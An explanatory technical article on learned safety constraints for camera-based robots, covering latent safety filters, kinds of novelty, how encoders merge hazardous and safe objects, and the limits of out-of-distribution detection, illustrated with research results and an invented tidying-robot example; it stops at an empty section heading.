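# Safety constraints on learned features when an agent meets something new

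## Safety constraints on learned features, and what counts as new

A safety constraint is a rule that an agent must follow while it pursues another task. For example, a robot arm may stack crates as long as it never strikes a person. Engineers traditionally write such rules by hand, using quantities they can measure, such as positions and speeds. This is harder for robots that work from camera images, so their designers often use two neural networks instead. The first compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the *features* or *latent state*. The second learns from labeled examples which feature values are associated with danger. The result is a *learned constraint*, whose only input is the features.

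Such a constraint depends on its training examples, and homes and streets keep producing things those examples didn't cover. An environment that can present objects, physical behavior or harms absent from the training data is an *open environment*. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) described coping with unfamiliar inputs as a largely unsolved problem for robots that work in open environments. There, a safety rule may return "safe" for something harmful that nobody had in mind when training it.

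### Why the rule is learned

Some constraints need no learning. To keep a gripper away from an obstacle, an engineer subtracts the minimum allowed distance from the actual distance between them and counts any negative result as a failure. This works because "too close" can be defined directly in terms of positions.

Most household accidents are different. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the examples of coffee that overflows because the robot pours too fast, dishes that fall when it pulls a mug from a crowded cupboard, and an open bag of candy that spills when the robot lifts it by the wrong end. A spill is easy to recognize in a photograph, but nobody has a formula over pixels that is negative exactly when a spill has happened. Exact measurements of the scene would only partly help, because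 the engineer would still need to describe how a soft bag, loose candy, a gripper and a table interact. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, add cases that depend on meaning and sequence and that no fixed distance captures, such as toppling one object by way of another or setting a heavy item on a fragile surface.

When there is no formula for a failure, people can mark the recorded images that show one, and a classifier learns the boundary from those labels. Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models (systems that take in images and answer questions in words) might eventually do the labeling. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy. It correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless scenes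 but only 56.4% of the failures, and two other models classified every image as safe. The team went back to distance formulas for its own experiments. So in mid-2026, what a learned constraint treated as a failure still came mostly from people, or from a simulator that people had programmed, and it covered the harms those people had thought to mark.

### From the scene to the decision

Getting from a real scene to a verdict takes a few steps. The notation follows *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026).

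Let x be the true state of the scene: where everything is, what it consists of, how it is moving. The robot has no direct access to x. Its sensors deliver an observation g(x), for example two camera images plus the angles of its joints. The *encoder* E, a trained network, turns that observation into the features:

z = E(g(x))

A *failure classifier* ℓ then assigns a number to each feature value z. By convention, ℓ(z) < 0 means failure and ℓ(z) > 0 means no failure. Finally, the *safety filter* takes the features and a proposed action u. Mootz and colleagues write the filter as a function r(z, u) that outputs 0 to let the action through or 1 to replace it with a *fallback*, such as stopping or backing away.

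Every step after the encoder depends on x only through z, so if two scenes produce the same features, the filter must treat them alike for every action, no matter how good the classifier is. The set of all scenes that share one feature value is the *fiber* of that value. Information can be lost at two points: the camera (g) may fail to record it, or the encoder (E) may drop it. A better encoder can recover information only in the second case.

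*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) sets out the standard account of a safety filter, which has three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and an intervention scheme that switches from the proposed action to the fallback. If the system starts in a condition from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the monitor's checks are correct, the system stays safe indefinitely. In a latent safety filter, training has to produce both the monitor and the fallback.

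Nakamura and colleagues built the version that much later work builds on. They first train a *world model*, which consists of the encoder and a network that predicts the next features from the current features and an action. In their full version, the encoder also takes in the previous prediction, so z can carry some memory of what happened before. Then they train ℓ on images that people or a simulator have labeled safe or unsafe. The training penalty is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for an unsafe one, where δ is a small positive margin. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7, and one that scores 1.4 has no penalty. Without the margin, ℓ could avoid all penalties by giving every image a zero.

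A classifier of present failures comes too late to prevent anything, because by the time it reacts the candy is on the table. The filter needs to know whether failure has become unavoidable. For this Nakamura and colleagues borrow from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system is bound to fail. They define a value V over features by

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions u of V(z′) }

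where z′ is the world model's prediction of the next features after action u. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the formula takes the average of V over them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upward but nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) = 0.6. The world model predicts that slowing down leads to a state of value −0.4 and tilting the bag to a state of value −0.2, and no other action does better. The inner maximum is then −0.2, and the minimum of 0.6 and −0.2 is −0.2. V is already negative because the spill will happen whatever the arm does. The filter therefore has to act one step earlier. It uses the world model to predict the features that would follow the proposed action, and it allows the action only if V there exceeds a threshold ε. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest predicted value. In theory ε could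 be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for errors and delays.

Nobody can solve this equation exactly over hundreds of feature dimensions (544 in one simulation), so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning, with all the trial and error taking place inside the world model's predictions. They also add a discount factor, which weakens the influence of the distant future and ensures that the equation has a single solution.

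The method works as intended on cases close to its training. In one simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. On a recorded failure, the classifier ℓ first detected a problem at step 28, when the red blocks were lying down, whereas V had turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, with a task policy trained on bad grasps, it cut the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%. With the filter, four of 15 runs had a spill, and three of those spilled a single Skittle. The samples are small, but the filter reduced failures substantially in both experiments.

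Nakamura and colleagues describe the filter as a best effort to keep the robot from failing "in its representation of the world". The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must contain some accidents. For the Skittles task, they recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 in which the arm deliberately spilled the candy. In another experiment, they left right turns out of the training data for a simulated car's world model. The filter then marked as hopeless those positions from which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but a gap can also make it too permissive.

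### A robot that tidies

In an invented example, a robot clears rooms by pushing things aside, but it must not push anything breakable. Its designers trained it on drinking glasses and cardboard boxes. Its encoder keeps two features, z = (a, b), where a is 1 for a transparent object and 0 for an opaque one, and b is 1 for a thin object and 0 for a thick one. A glass is (1, 1) and a cardboard box is (0, 0).

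Here ℓ(z) < 0 means that pushing the object in front of the robot would count as a failure. The outcome depends on a single push, so the example needs no forecast and no V. After training, ℓ is negative at (1, 1) and positive at (0, 0), and it classifies every object in the training set correctly.

Then the robot enters a house with a porcelain bowl on the floor. Porcelain is opaque and thin, so the bowl's features are (0, 1). No training object had those features, so the encoder's output does distinguish the bowl from everything in training. But the classifier had no label for that value, so the sign of ℓ at (0, 1) depends on how the fitting procedure happened to extrapolate.

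A battery pack in the next room can catch fire if something crushes it. It is opaque and thick, so its features are (0, 0), the same as cardboard. The robot may push it against a wall with full confidence. Training on more glasses and boxes would not change this, and neither would a better classifier on the same two features.

Real encoders keep far more than two numbers. The one on the Skittles robot produced 256 patches of 384 numbers each. But the size of the output doesn't determine which features an encoder keeps. Mootz and colleagues cite results in which an encoder perfectly meets the usual training objective of a world model while keeping only features irrelevant to control.

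### What "new" means

The bowl and the battery pack are both new to the robot in the everyday sense, but that sense is too loose to build on. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, which loosely means one that the process behind the training data would almost never produce. *Novelty* also has at least two competing meanings. Some researchers define it relative to an agent, so a thing is new if that particular agent has experienced nothing like it. Others define it as a difference between two environments, regardless of who is in them. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) argue for the second meaning because two agents with different histories never face the same novelty in the first sense, so a test that uses it cannot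 compare them fairly.

That is a good argument for people who design benchmarks, but the first meaning is the relevant one for a learned constraint, because whether the rule can be trusted on a porcelain bowl depends on what this encoder and this classifier learned from. A situation is novel for a learned constraint if it differs by more than some tolerance from every situation in the data that trained the encoder, the world model and the classifier. Someone has to choose the measure of difference and the tolerance, and those choices largely determine which situations count as novel.

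**Rare but familiar events** fall outside the definition. A drinking glass on its side, half under a curtain, may appear in only one of ten thousand scenes, but it is still a glass in a room. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, defines an outlier as an unlikely sample from the usual distribution and a novelty as a sample from a region the distribution did not previously cover. Rare events can be just as dangerous as new ones. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may fail on rare inputs even if the world has not changed since training. The remedy is different, though, because designers who keep collecting scenes with glasses and boxes will eventually record the glass under the curtain but never the battery pack.

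**A new mix of known things** is the mildest kind of real novelty. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) defines it precisely as a case where two features each occur somewhere in the training data, but very probably never in the same example, and every test example has both. The bowl, as the encoder registers it, fits this description because the robot has encountered opaque things and thin things, but never something both opaque and thin.

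**A new object** belongs to a category absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this *semantic shift* and distinguishes it from *covariate shift*, in which the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. For a system trained in daylight with no bicycle category, a bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift. Tabbara and colleagues tested new objects on a filter that takes its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They replaced the milk box, wine bottle and black book from training with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, and kept the layout the same. The rate of collisions with the forbidden object rose from 26% to 52% in a grasping task and from 38% to 56% in a wiping task. These objects were new to the filter but probably not to its encoder, which other researchers had already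 trained on a much broader collection of images. So a broadly trained encoder does not by itself make the filter generalize to new objects.

**New dynamics** means that things respond differently to the same action. Nakamura and colleagues tested their Skittles filter with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth over the table, and nothing spilled. But the filter failed to prevent spills with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and more papery. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the candy fell, but the intervention was not enough. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the bags as similar while the world model kept predicting the motion of a Skittles bag. Changes in dynamics can also be gradual. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose motors wear out slowly until its learned model of flight is dangerously wrong.

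**A new kind of harm** is the hardest of these for a fixed constraint. The tidying robot's labels record whether an object breaks, so even a perfect detector of breakage would allow a battery pack to burn. Researchers have started to make constraints adjustable for this reason. The original latent safety filter requires computing V again for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the constraint while the robot is running, using similarity in feature space, and Tabbara and colleagues let the user specify it in language. Each of these methods still needs a person who knows about the danger and identifies it.

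One object can fall under several of these headings. The battery pack is a new object that brings a new harm, and if it deforms under pressure in a way cardboard never did, it also brings new dynamics.

### Object novelties and action novelties in NovGrid

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that lets researchers produce novelty on demand in experiments. It is built on MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. NovGrid changes the world at a moment unknown to the agent. For example, the yellow key may stop opening the door, so that only the blue one works.

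Their main division is between object novelties and action novelties. An *object novelty* adds, removes or alters things in the environment, as when a door that was always open is now locked. An *action novelty* changes what the agent's actions do or when they are available, as when a step forward covers two squares instead of one or picking something up takes two attempts. A second, independent distinction is between changes to a single property of one thing and changes to a relation between things, such as which key fits which door. The third distinction is based on the shortest route to the goal, which becomes longer after a *barrier* novelty, becomes shorter after a *shortcut* novelty, and stays the same length after a *delta* novelty. Eleven ready-made changes cover all the combinations.

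These categories suit the study of how fast an agent relearns its task better than they suit questions of safety. Balloch and colleagues assume that the agent's mission stays the same throughout, which excludes new kinds of harm. They would class the battery pack as an object novelty and, because the room takes as many pushes to tidy as before, as a delta, the same class as a goal that has moved to another square. Their scheme doesn't record that the battery pack, unlike the moved goal, can burn the house down. The framework of Molineaux and colleagues does allow for new kinds of harm. Besides changes to the dynamics, it covers changes to the process that generates scenarios, which includes the criteria for scoring the agent's performance.

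A later dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), restates the NovGrid scheme and defines a novelty as a sudden, previously unseen change that nobody could have anticipated. It notes that this definition excludes gradual drift and changes in other agents' behavior, both of which are common in real deployments.

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), a paper on planning, gives a different formal definition. It describes what an agent knows as a set of entities, a set of properties and relations, a set of states and a set of operations. Novelty consists of further entities, states and operations that do not overlap with the known ones, along with properties unknown to the agent. The definition is precise, but it also assumes that novelty halts the agent's plan, and the agent in the paper's system detects novelty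 when an operation does not have its usual effect. Such an agent would not detect anything new about the battery pack until the fire starts, because pushing it has the usual effect until then.

### New to the world, to the sensors or to the agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general account, which distinguishes cases by where in the chain something is new. Its definitions translate readily into the notation above. Let H be the full record of world states the agent has been through, though the agent may have forgotten most of them.

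A state x is a *world novelty* if its difference from every state in H exceeds a threshold:

min over x′ in H of D_w(x′, x) > δ_w

It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds for a second measure D_o, with its own threshold δ_o, which compares states only after they have passed through the sensors g. It is an *agent novelty* if the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state reserved for new things. Boult and colleagues explicitly say that an observation the agent matches to the wrong internal state is not an agent novelty, which matters a great deal for safety.

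They also measure *regret*, the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best action. World regret compares the agent with a decision-maker who knows everything, while observation regret compares it with the best decision anyone could reach from the sensor data. A novelty is *unanimous* if it is new at all three levels, *imperceptible* if the sensors do not register it, and *ignored* if the agent fails to flag it. A *faux* novelty looks new but is not. A *managed* novelty is real but causes almost no regret, and a *nuisance* novelty is one for which the two measures of regret conflict.

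The tidying robot as described so far cannot have an agent novelty. Its classifier returns a positive or a negative number for every input and has no third answer, so everything new is ignored. Suppose its designers add the simplest *novelty detector*, a check on whether the current feature value ever occurred in training. This detector gives the following results in the hard cases.

| What the robot meets | New in the world | New to the camera | Features | Harm if pushed | Type of novelty |
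|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcelain bowl | yes | yes | (0, 1), new | yes | unanimous |
| Battery pack in plain view | yes | yes | (0, 0), same as cardboard | yes, if crushed | ignored |
| Battery pack inside a cardboard box | yes | no | (0, 0), same as cardboard | yes, if crushed | imperceptible, ignored, nuisance |
| Block of clear acrylic | yes | yes | (1, 0), new | no | unanimous, managed |
| Cardboard box seen through glare, so that it looks transparent | no | yes | (1, 0), new | no | faux, managed |

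The two battery packs cause the same fire for different reasons. The camera records the one in plain view, but the encoder discards the difference, which another encoder could keep. The other pack is hidden in a cardboard box, and the image shows only an ordinary box. Observation regret is zero in that case because nobody who had only that image could have done better. The robot would need another sensor, or someone to tell it what is inside.

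The bowl and the battery pack also differ in statistical terms. Sinha and colleagues call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, and *concept shift* when that relation changes. They mention that concept shift can happen abruptly if an important unobserved feature differs between training and use. In the feature space, the bowl is an input that did not occur before. The battery pack leaves the inputs unchanged, since the value (0, 0) is as common as before, but that value no longer reliably means "safe to push".

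The acrylic block shows the opposite problem. The detector correctly flags it as new, but pushing it would have done no harm. Boult and colleagues also found harmless novelty in CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length did not affect the performance of a near-optimal agent that still assumed the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce its performance, and stronger forces reduced it more. How new something is doesn't determine how dangerous it is, and a robot that stops for everything new will get little tidying done.

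All of these verdicts depend on the measures D_w and D_o, which people have to write down. Boult and colleagues let the measures vary with the task, so that differences irrelevant to the task count as zero, but they warn against deciding too early what is relevant, because the effects of a new thing are hard to predict. Someone who knows that crushed batteries burn would place the battery pack far from a cardboard box, but a person who doesn't know this and compares objects by size, weight and fragility could place the two very close together. By that measure, the robot would have met nothing new.

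## New hazards that the features cannot tell from safe things

The tidying robot's constraint fails on the battery pack because the encoder gives the pack the same features as a cardboard box. The classifier, which runs after the encoder, makes no mistake about the objects it learned from.

### One verdict for two objects

A fiber is the set of states that share one feature value. Mootz and colleagues call a fiber *contaminated* for an action u if u is safe in one of those states and hazardous in another. They call an action hazardous if the fallback can no longer prevent a failure once the robot has taken it. The box and the battery pack share the fiber of (0, 0), which is contaminated for a hard push against a wall but clean for stopping, since stopping harms neither object.

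Any rule r that reads only the features and the action is wrong about at least one state in a contaminated fiber. The proof takes two lines:

1. Two states x and x′ in the fiber have the same z, so r(z, u) is the same for both.
2. The action u is safe in x and hazardous in x′, so the shared answer is wrong for one of them.

The proof doesn't depend on how r works, so it also covers a larger classifier, the value function V, and a filter that relies on a world model's forecasts. Those forecasts start from z and continue a new scene as if it were the familiar one. Randomizing the rule doesn't help either, because a rule that refuses the push with probability p is wrong about the box with probability p and about the pack with probability 1 − p, which always add up to 1. The designers can either accept the fire or stop the robot from pushing cardboard.

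This fiber was clean until the pack arrived, because no object in the training homes with features (0, 0) was dangerous to push. The designers could have checked every fiber against all their data and found nothing wrong. A new object can contaminate a fiber without any change to the encoder, the classifier or the features.

A similar proof applies to sensors. States that give the same observation form a fiber of the sensor, and every encoder gives them the same features. Each fiber of the features therefore consists of one or more sensor fibers. A different encoder can separate sensor fibers that were merged, but no encoder can split one, so none can distinguish a cardboard box with a battery pack hidden inside from a box that gives the same observation.

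### When the sensor misses the hazard

This failure also occurred on a real robot, with nothing hidden in a box. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the constraint that the wax must stay below 72 °C. They trained one latent safety filter on color images and another on color plus infrared images. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the filter with color images alone failed to do so in 85% of them.

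Kim and colleagues also estimated how much information each kind of image contains about safety. They used *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, scaled so that 0 means the image contains no information about the safety label and 1 means it fully determines the label. Color images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem with color images, because a simple classifier on their features was right 87.0% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to 62.6% when the researchers weighted safe and unsafe scenes equally.

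A second task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can't show whether the bottle contains rice until some has spilled. When the bottle was full, the world model trained on color images put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. A model with an added touch sensor made that mistake once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then adjusted both filters by conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, so that each would let through about 12% of the spills. Both let through 14%. But the filter with touch allowed the robot to pour from an empty bottle in 60% of trials, while the filter without touch allowed it in only 18%. A filter that cannot tell a full bottle from an empty one can still prevent most spills, but only by also blocking most harmless pours.

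Kim and colleagues trained another wax filter whose encoder received only color images, while its world model had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though its features carried no more information about safety than before (0.15 on the same scale). This need not contradict the proof. The model probably learned that lifting a pan cools it, without learning to estimate how hot a given pan is. The filter made up for this by intervening earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and the temperatures at which it intervened varied much more.

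### How much safety can vary within a fiber

Some contaminated fibers matter more than others. If the states in a fiber range from "very safe" to "just unsafe", a modest safety margin may be enough. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this range with the *fiber defect*. Let h(x) be the true safety of a state, with negative values for unsafe states, and choose one reference state x_z in each fiber. The defect is

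D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all states x in the fiber that the system can reach

If a filter correctly judges the reference state, true safety can be lower than that judgment by at most D(z).

In one example, the state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. In one version, x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ changes at the rate 0.5 − a·x₂, and true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂. x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so h never falls below 0.1. The reference state x₂ = 0 has h = 0.5, so the defect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With a = 0.4, x₂ drifts up to 1.25 and h falls to −0.125, which is a failure. If a is negative, x₂ can grow forever and the defect is infinite. The features are the same in all three cases, so a filter that computes 1 − x₁ always outputs 0.5.

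The world model in this example correctly predicts that x₁ will stay where it is, so a monitor that checks for prediction errors would find none. Mootz and colleagues prove that no function of the features can certify safety when the hidden part is unstable, leaves no trace in the features and can lower safety without limit. They also prove that under these conditions no monitor can detect the failure, even from the full history of features and actions. A plausible physical example is a damaged battery cell that heats itself up inside an unchanged casing. If the hidden part settles down by itself, a finite margin can cover it.

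They show the same thing on a cart that balances a pole on a four-meter track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Two runs begin with the same tilt, one with the cart at rest in the middle and the other with the cart 1.5 meters to one side and moving. The features are identical throughout both runs, but the carts leave the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

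The team also trained 60 small encoders on the cart, half of them with an extra term that rewarded features from which the cart's position could be recovered. This term lowered the median estimated defect from 0.803 (about 1.6 meters of track) to 0.032. The world model's error averaged 0.96 without the term and 1.29 with it, and the ranges overlapped, so an engineer who chose encoders by how well they predict would have had no reason to choose the better ones. All the encoders received the cart's true state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In ordinary runs, 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track, so the difference between the two groups was in what anyone could guarantee about them.

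### Counting mixed cells in logged data

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for h. Household robots have neither, as the previous section explained, but they do have logs of what they did and whether it went wrong. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues get a measure from such logs alone.

Features are continuous, so two logged cases almost never have exactly the same z, and no fiber ever appears contaminated in the data. The measure therefore groups similar features and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous case. Here is an invented log of 80 safe and 20 hazardous pushes:

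| Cell | Safe cases | Hazardous cases | Verdict if no logged hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | allow |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | refuse |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | refuse |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | refuse |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 contain hazards and together hold 40 of the 80 safe pushes, so the overlap is one half. A filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no logged hazard through must refuse every push in these three cells. It can allow every push in the other cells, so the overlap is exactly the minimum share of safe pushes it must refuse. Most of the safe pushes it refuses are in cell 2, which contains a single hazard. A filter that also allowed pushes in cell 2 would miss one hazard in 20 and refuse only 10 safe pushes instead of 40.

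If the battery pack lands in cell 1, among 40 harmless cardboard boxes, the filter allows the push. The overlap of one half did not reflect this danger, because overlap measures only how badly an encoder mixes up known hazards with safe things. Once someone logs the fire, cell 1 holds (40, 1) and the overlap rises to 80/80, so the filter would have to refuse every safe push in the log.

The number also depends on cell size. With very small cells, each case would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero, so the number is useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same resolution. Mootz and colleagues used it that way in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor with a block at a random spot. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as hazardous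 if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

They compared three encoders. The first comes from an ordinary world model trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same world model, also trained to predict safety labels. The third is a separate, much smaller encoder trained only on safety labels. For each encoder, they trained the same kind of classifier and set its threshold to let through about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

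| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, no safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

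The ordinary world model received images of the block, but its features did not retain information about it. Its filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, and in 116 of the 600 pairs it allowed the action in both, even though the ball would crash in one. The separate encoder did retain this information, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. This filter allowed collisions with walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters and 37% without a filter.

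The two columns on accepted hazards matter most for new dangers. All three filters met the 2% target for hazards overall, but the ordinary world model's filter let through 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. An average error rate can be low even when a filter lets through one kind of hazard much more often. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, so the exact figures may not apply to other robots. The separate encoder kept information about the block because the block decided many of its training labels. Nothing in that training would make an encoder keep a property that had never decided a label.

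### Why training drops the telling features

An encoder has limited use for anything that doesn't help with its training task. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. They split each image x into two independent parts: x_y, which determines the class y, and x_d, which marks the domain and is the same throughout training. An idealized learner minimizes

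I(x; z) − β·I(z; y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between the terms. The learner pays for everything the features retain about the image and earns a reward only for what they reveal about the class. Information about x_d adds to the cost and earns nothing, so the best features contain none of it: I(x_d; z) = 0. Real networks compress less thoroughly than this, and the team's experiments measure the effect on detection rather than the information itself.

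The team trained a classifier on images of colon tissue and used its confidence to screen out foreign images, with a threshold that let through 95% of ordinary tissue images. On average, it also let through 53.0% of images from unrelated collections, including handwritten digits and street numbers. Every object in the tidying robot's training was chemically inert, so features that distinguish inert objects from reactive ones would not have affected any label.

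A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), measured how many independent directions the features use. The network outputs 2,048 numbers per image, but after training on colon tissue these varied along only about five directions. Six of the eight image collections tested showed this severe collapse. The other two, pictures of rocks and of household waste, kept many more directions because images within each class differ a lot. A robot trained in varied homes may therefore be somewhat less prone to this collapse.

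*Feature collapse* is also the name of an older and more general finding. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the term for networks that map unfamiliar inputs to the same part of feature space as familiar ones. They studied models that estimate their own uncertainty from distances between features, and found that the training objective rewards squeezing features together. Their remedy keeps distances between features within fixed bounds of the distances between the inputs. They tested whether the models could distinguish everyday photographs from street numbers, using AUROC, the chance that a new image gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. With the remedy, one model's AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 and another's from 0.876 to 0.958, with no loss of accuracy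 on the original task.

The models with and without the constraint also had different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The constraint preserves differences only in proportion to how much the inputs differ. Street numbers look very different from photographs of animals, but a battery pack in a brown sleeve may differ from a box by only a few small markings.

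### Detectors that look for the familiar

Collapse also affects the tools engineers use to find new objects. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that image-based novelty detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one of their networks, a picture of a known kind of object strongly activated about ten features on average, while a picture of an unknown kind activated about six.

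To check that these features belonged to the object rather than the background, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features changed. In the image that their detector scored as most novel, about 83% of the drop in the familiarity score came from features that normally signal a known object. If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should also make it look new. When they blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, barely above guessing.

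The battery pack is a hard case for such a detector because it has every feature the robot expects of cardboard. Dietterich and Guyer describe a related case, in which a new object goes unnoticed because a familiar object next to it activates all the usual features. They compare the networks to kittens that Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised among stripes of a single orientation in a 1970 experiment. The kittens were nearly blind to lines at right angles to those stripes. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that the limitation appears to be inherent in learning features from data that lacks the new categories.

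Later work mostly supports them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network's training had never required it to separate cats from dogs. On difficult datasets, even a linear classifier given the unfair advantage of training on features from both the familiar and the new images could not separate the two completely, though a more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better. Restricting the distance measure to the most informative features raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, so some errors occurred because the detector failed to use differences that the networks had kept.

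*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) presents a partial way around the limitation. It uses a type of network whose entire computation on a given image can be written as a single linear map. Comparing that map with the image shows how much of the image the encoder responded to, and a poor match suggests that it ignored some content. Adding this score to an ordinary familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on hard benchmarks. The two-line proof still holds because this detector uses the image as well as the features, which lets it find content that the encoder dropped, as long as the camera recorded it.

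### Richer sensors and broader encoders

Engineers can object that this problem comes from poor equipment. With more sensors and an encoder trained on a vast range of images, the sets of states that share the same features (fibers) become smaller, and fewer of them contain both safe and hazardous states.

This is partly right for sensors. The infrared camera solved the wax problem, and *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) describes a similar case in which a robot arm must ignore the mirror image of a target. The arm succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with color images alone, and adding a thermal camera raised this to 12. Yet the paper's full model, which also had thermal input, succeeded in only 4 of 20 without its safety filter. Adding a sensor can split the sensor's fibers but never merge them. However, the encoder then has to learn from the enlarged input and may drop something else, just as the encoder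 in the maze dropped a block that was in plain view. Someone also has to choose a sensor that suits the harm. A thermal camera shows a hot pan, but a battery pack and a box at room temperature look much alike in its images.

Broadly trained encoders have a mixed record. Dietterich and Guyer found that training on 80 extra categories raised AUROC for new categories from 0.757 to 0.886. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder trained without labels on a huge and varied collection of images. A detector based on its features missed only 0.9% of images from foreign domains, such as X-rays, but 79.7% of images that showed a new class within the familiar domain. In the household waste collection, which is the closest to the tidying robot's work, it missed 87.2% of the new-class images.

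That result could mean that DINOv2's features lack the details that separate one kind of waste from another, or that the features contain those details but a simple distance measure misses them. Yang and colleagues favor the first explanation but acknowledge that poor detection doesn't prove the details are missing. If the details are present, a classifier given a few labeled batteries could use them.

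A broad encoder can also lose its breadth with further training. When Yang and colleagues continued training DINOv2 on a single domain, its features lost directions and the detector's misses rose overall. They countered this by training networks to reproduce the information an untouched copy of DINOv2 retains beyond the class labels. This reduced misses on foreign domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for distance-based detectors.

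Better equipment makes contaminated fibers rarer, and the evidence favors using it. But even if the features separate hazards from safe things perfectly, the classifier still has to judge combinations of features it never saw in training. Suppose the tidying robot gets a scale, and its encoder adds a third feature that is 1 for heavy objects and 0 for light ones. The cardboard box becomes (0, 0, 0) and the battery pack (0, 0, 1), so a rule can now tell them apart. But no object in training had the features (0, 0, 1), so the sign of ℓ there is as arbitrary as it is for the porcelain bowl.

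## New hazards that the features show but the constraint misjudges

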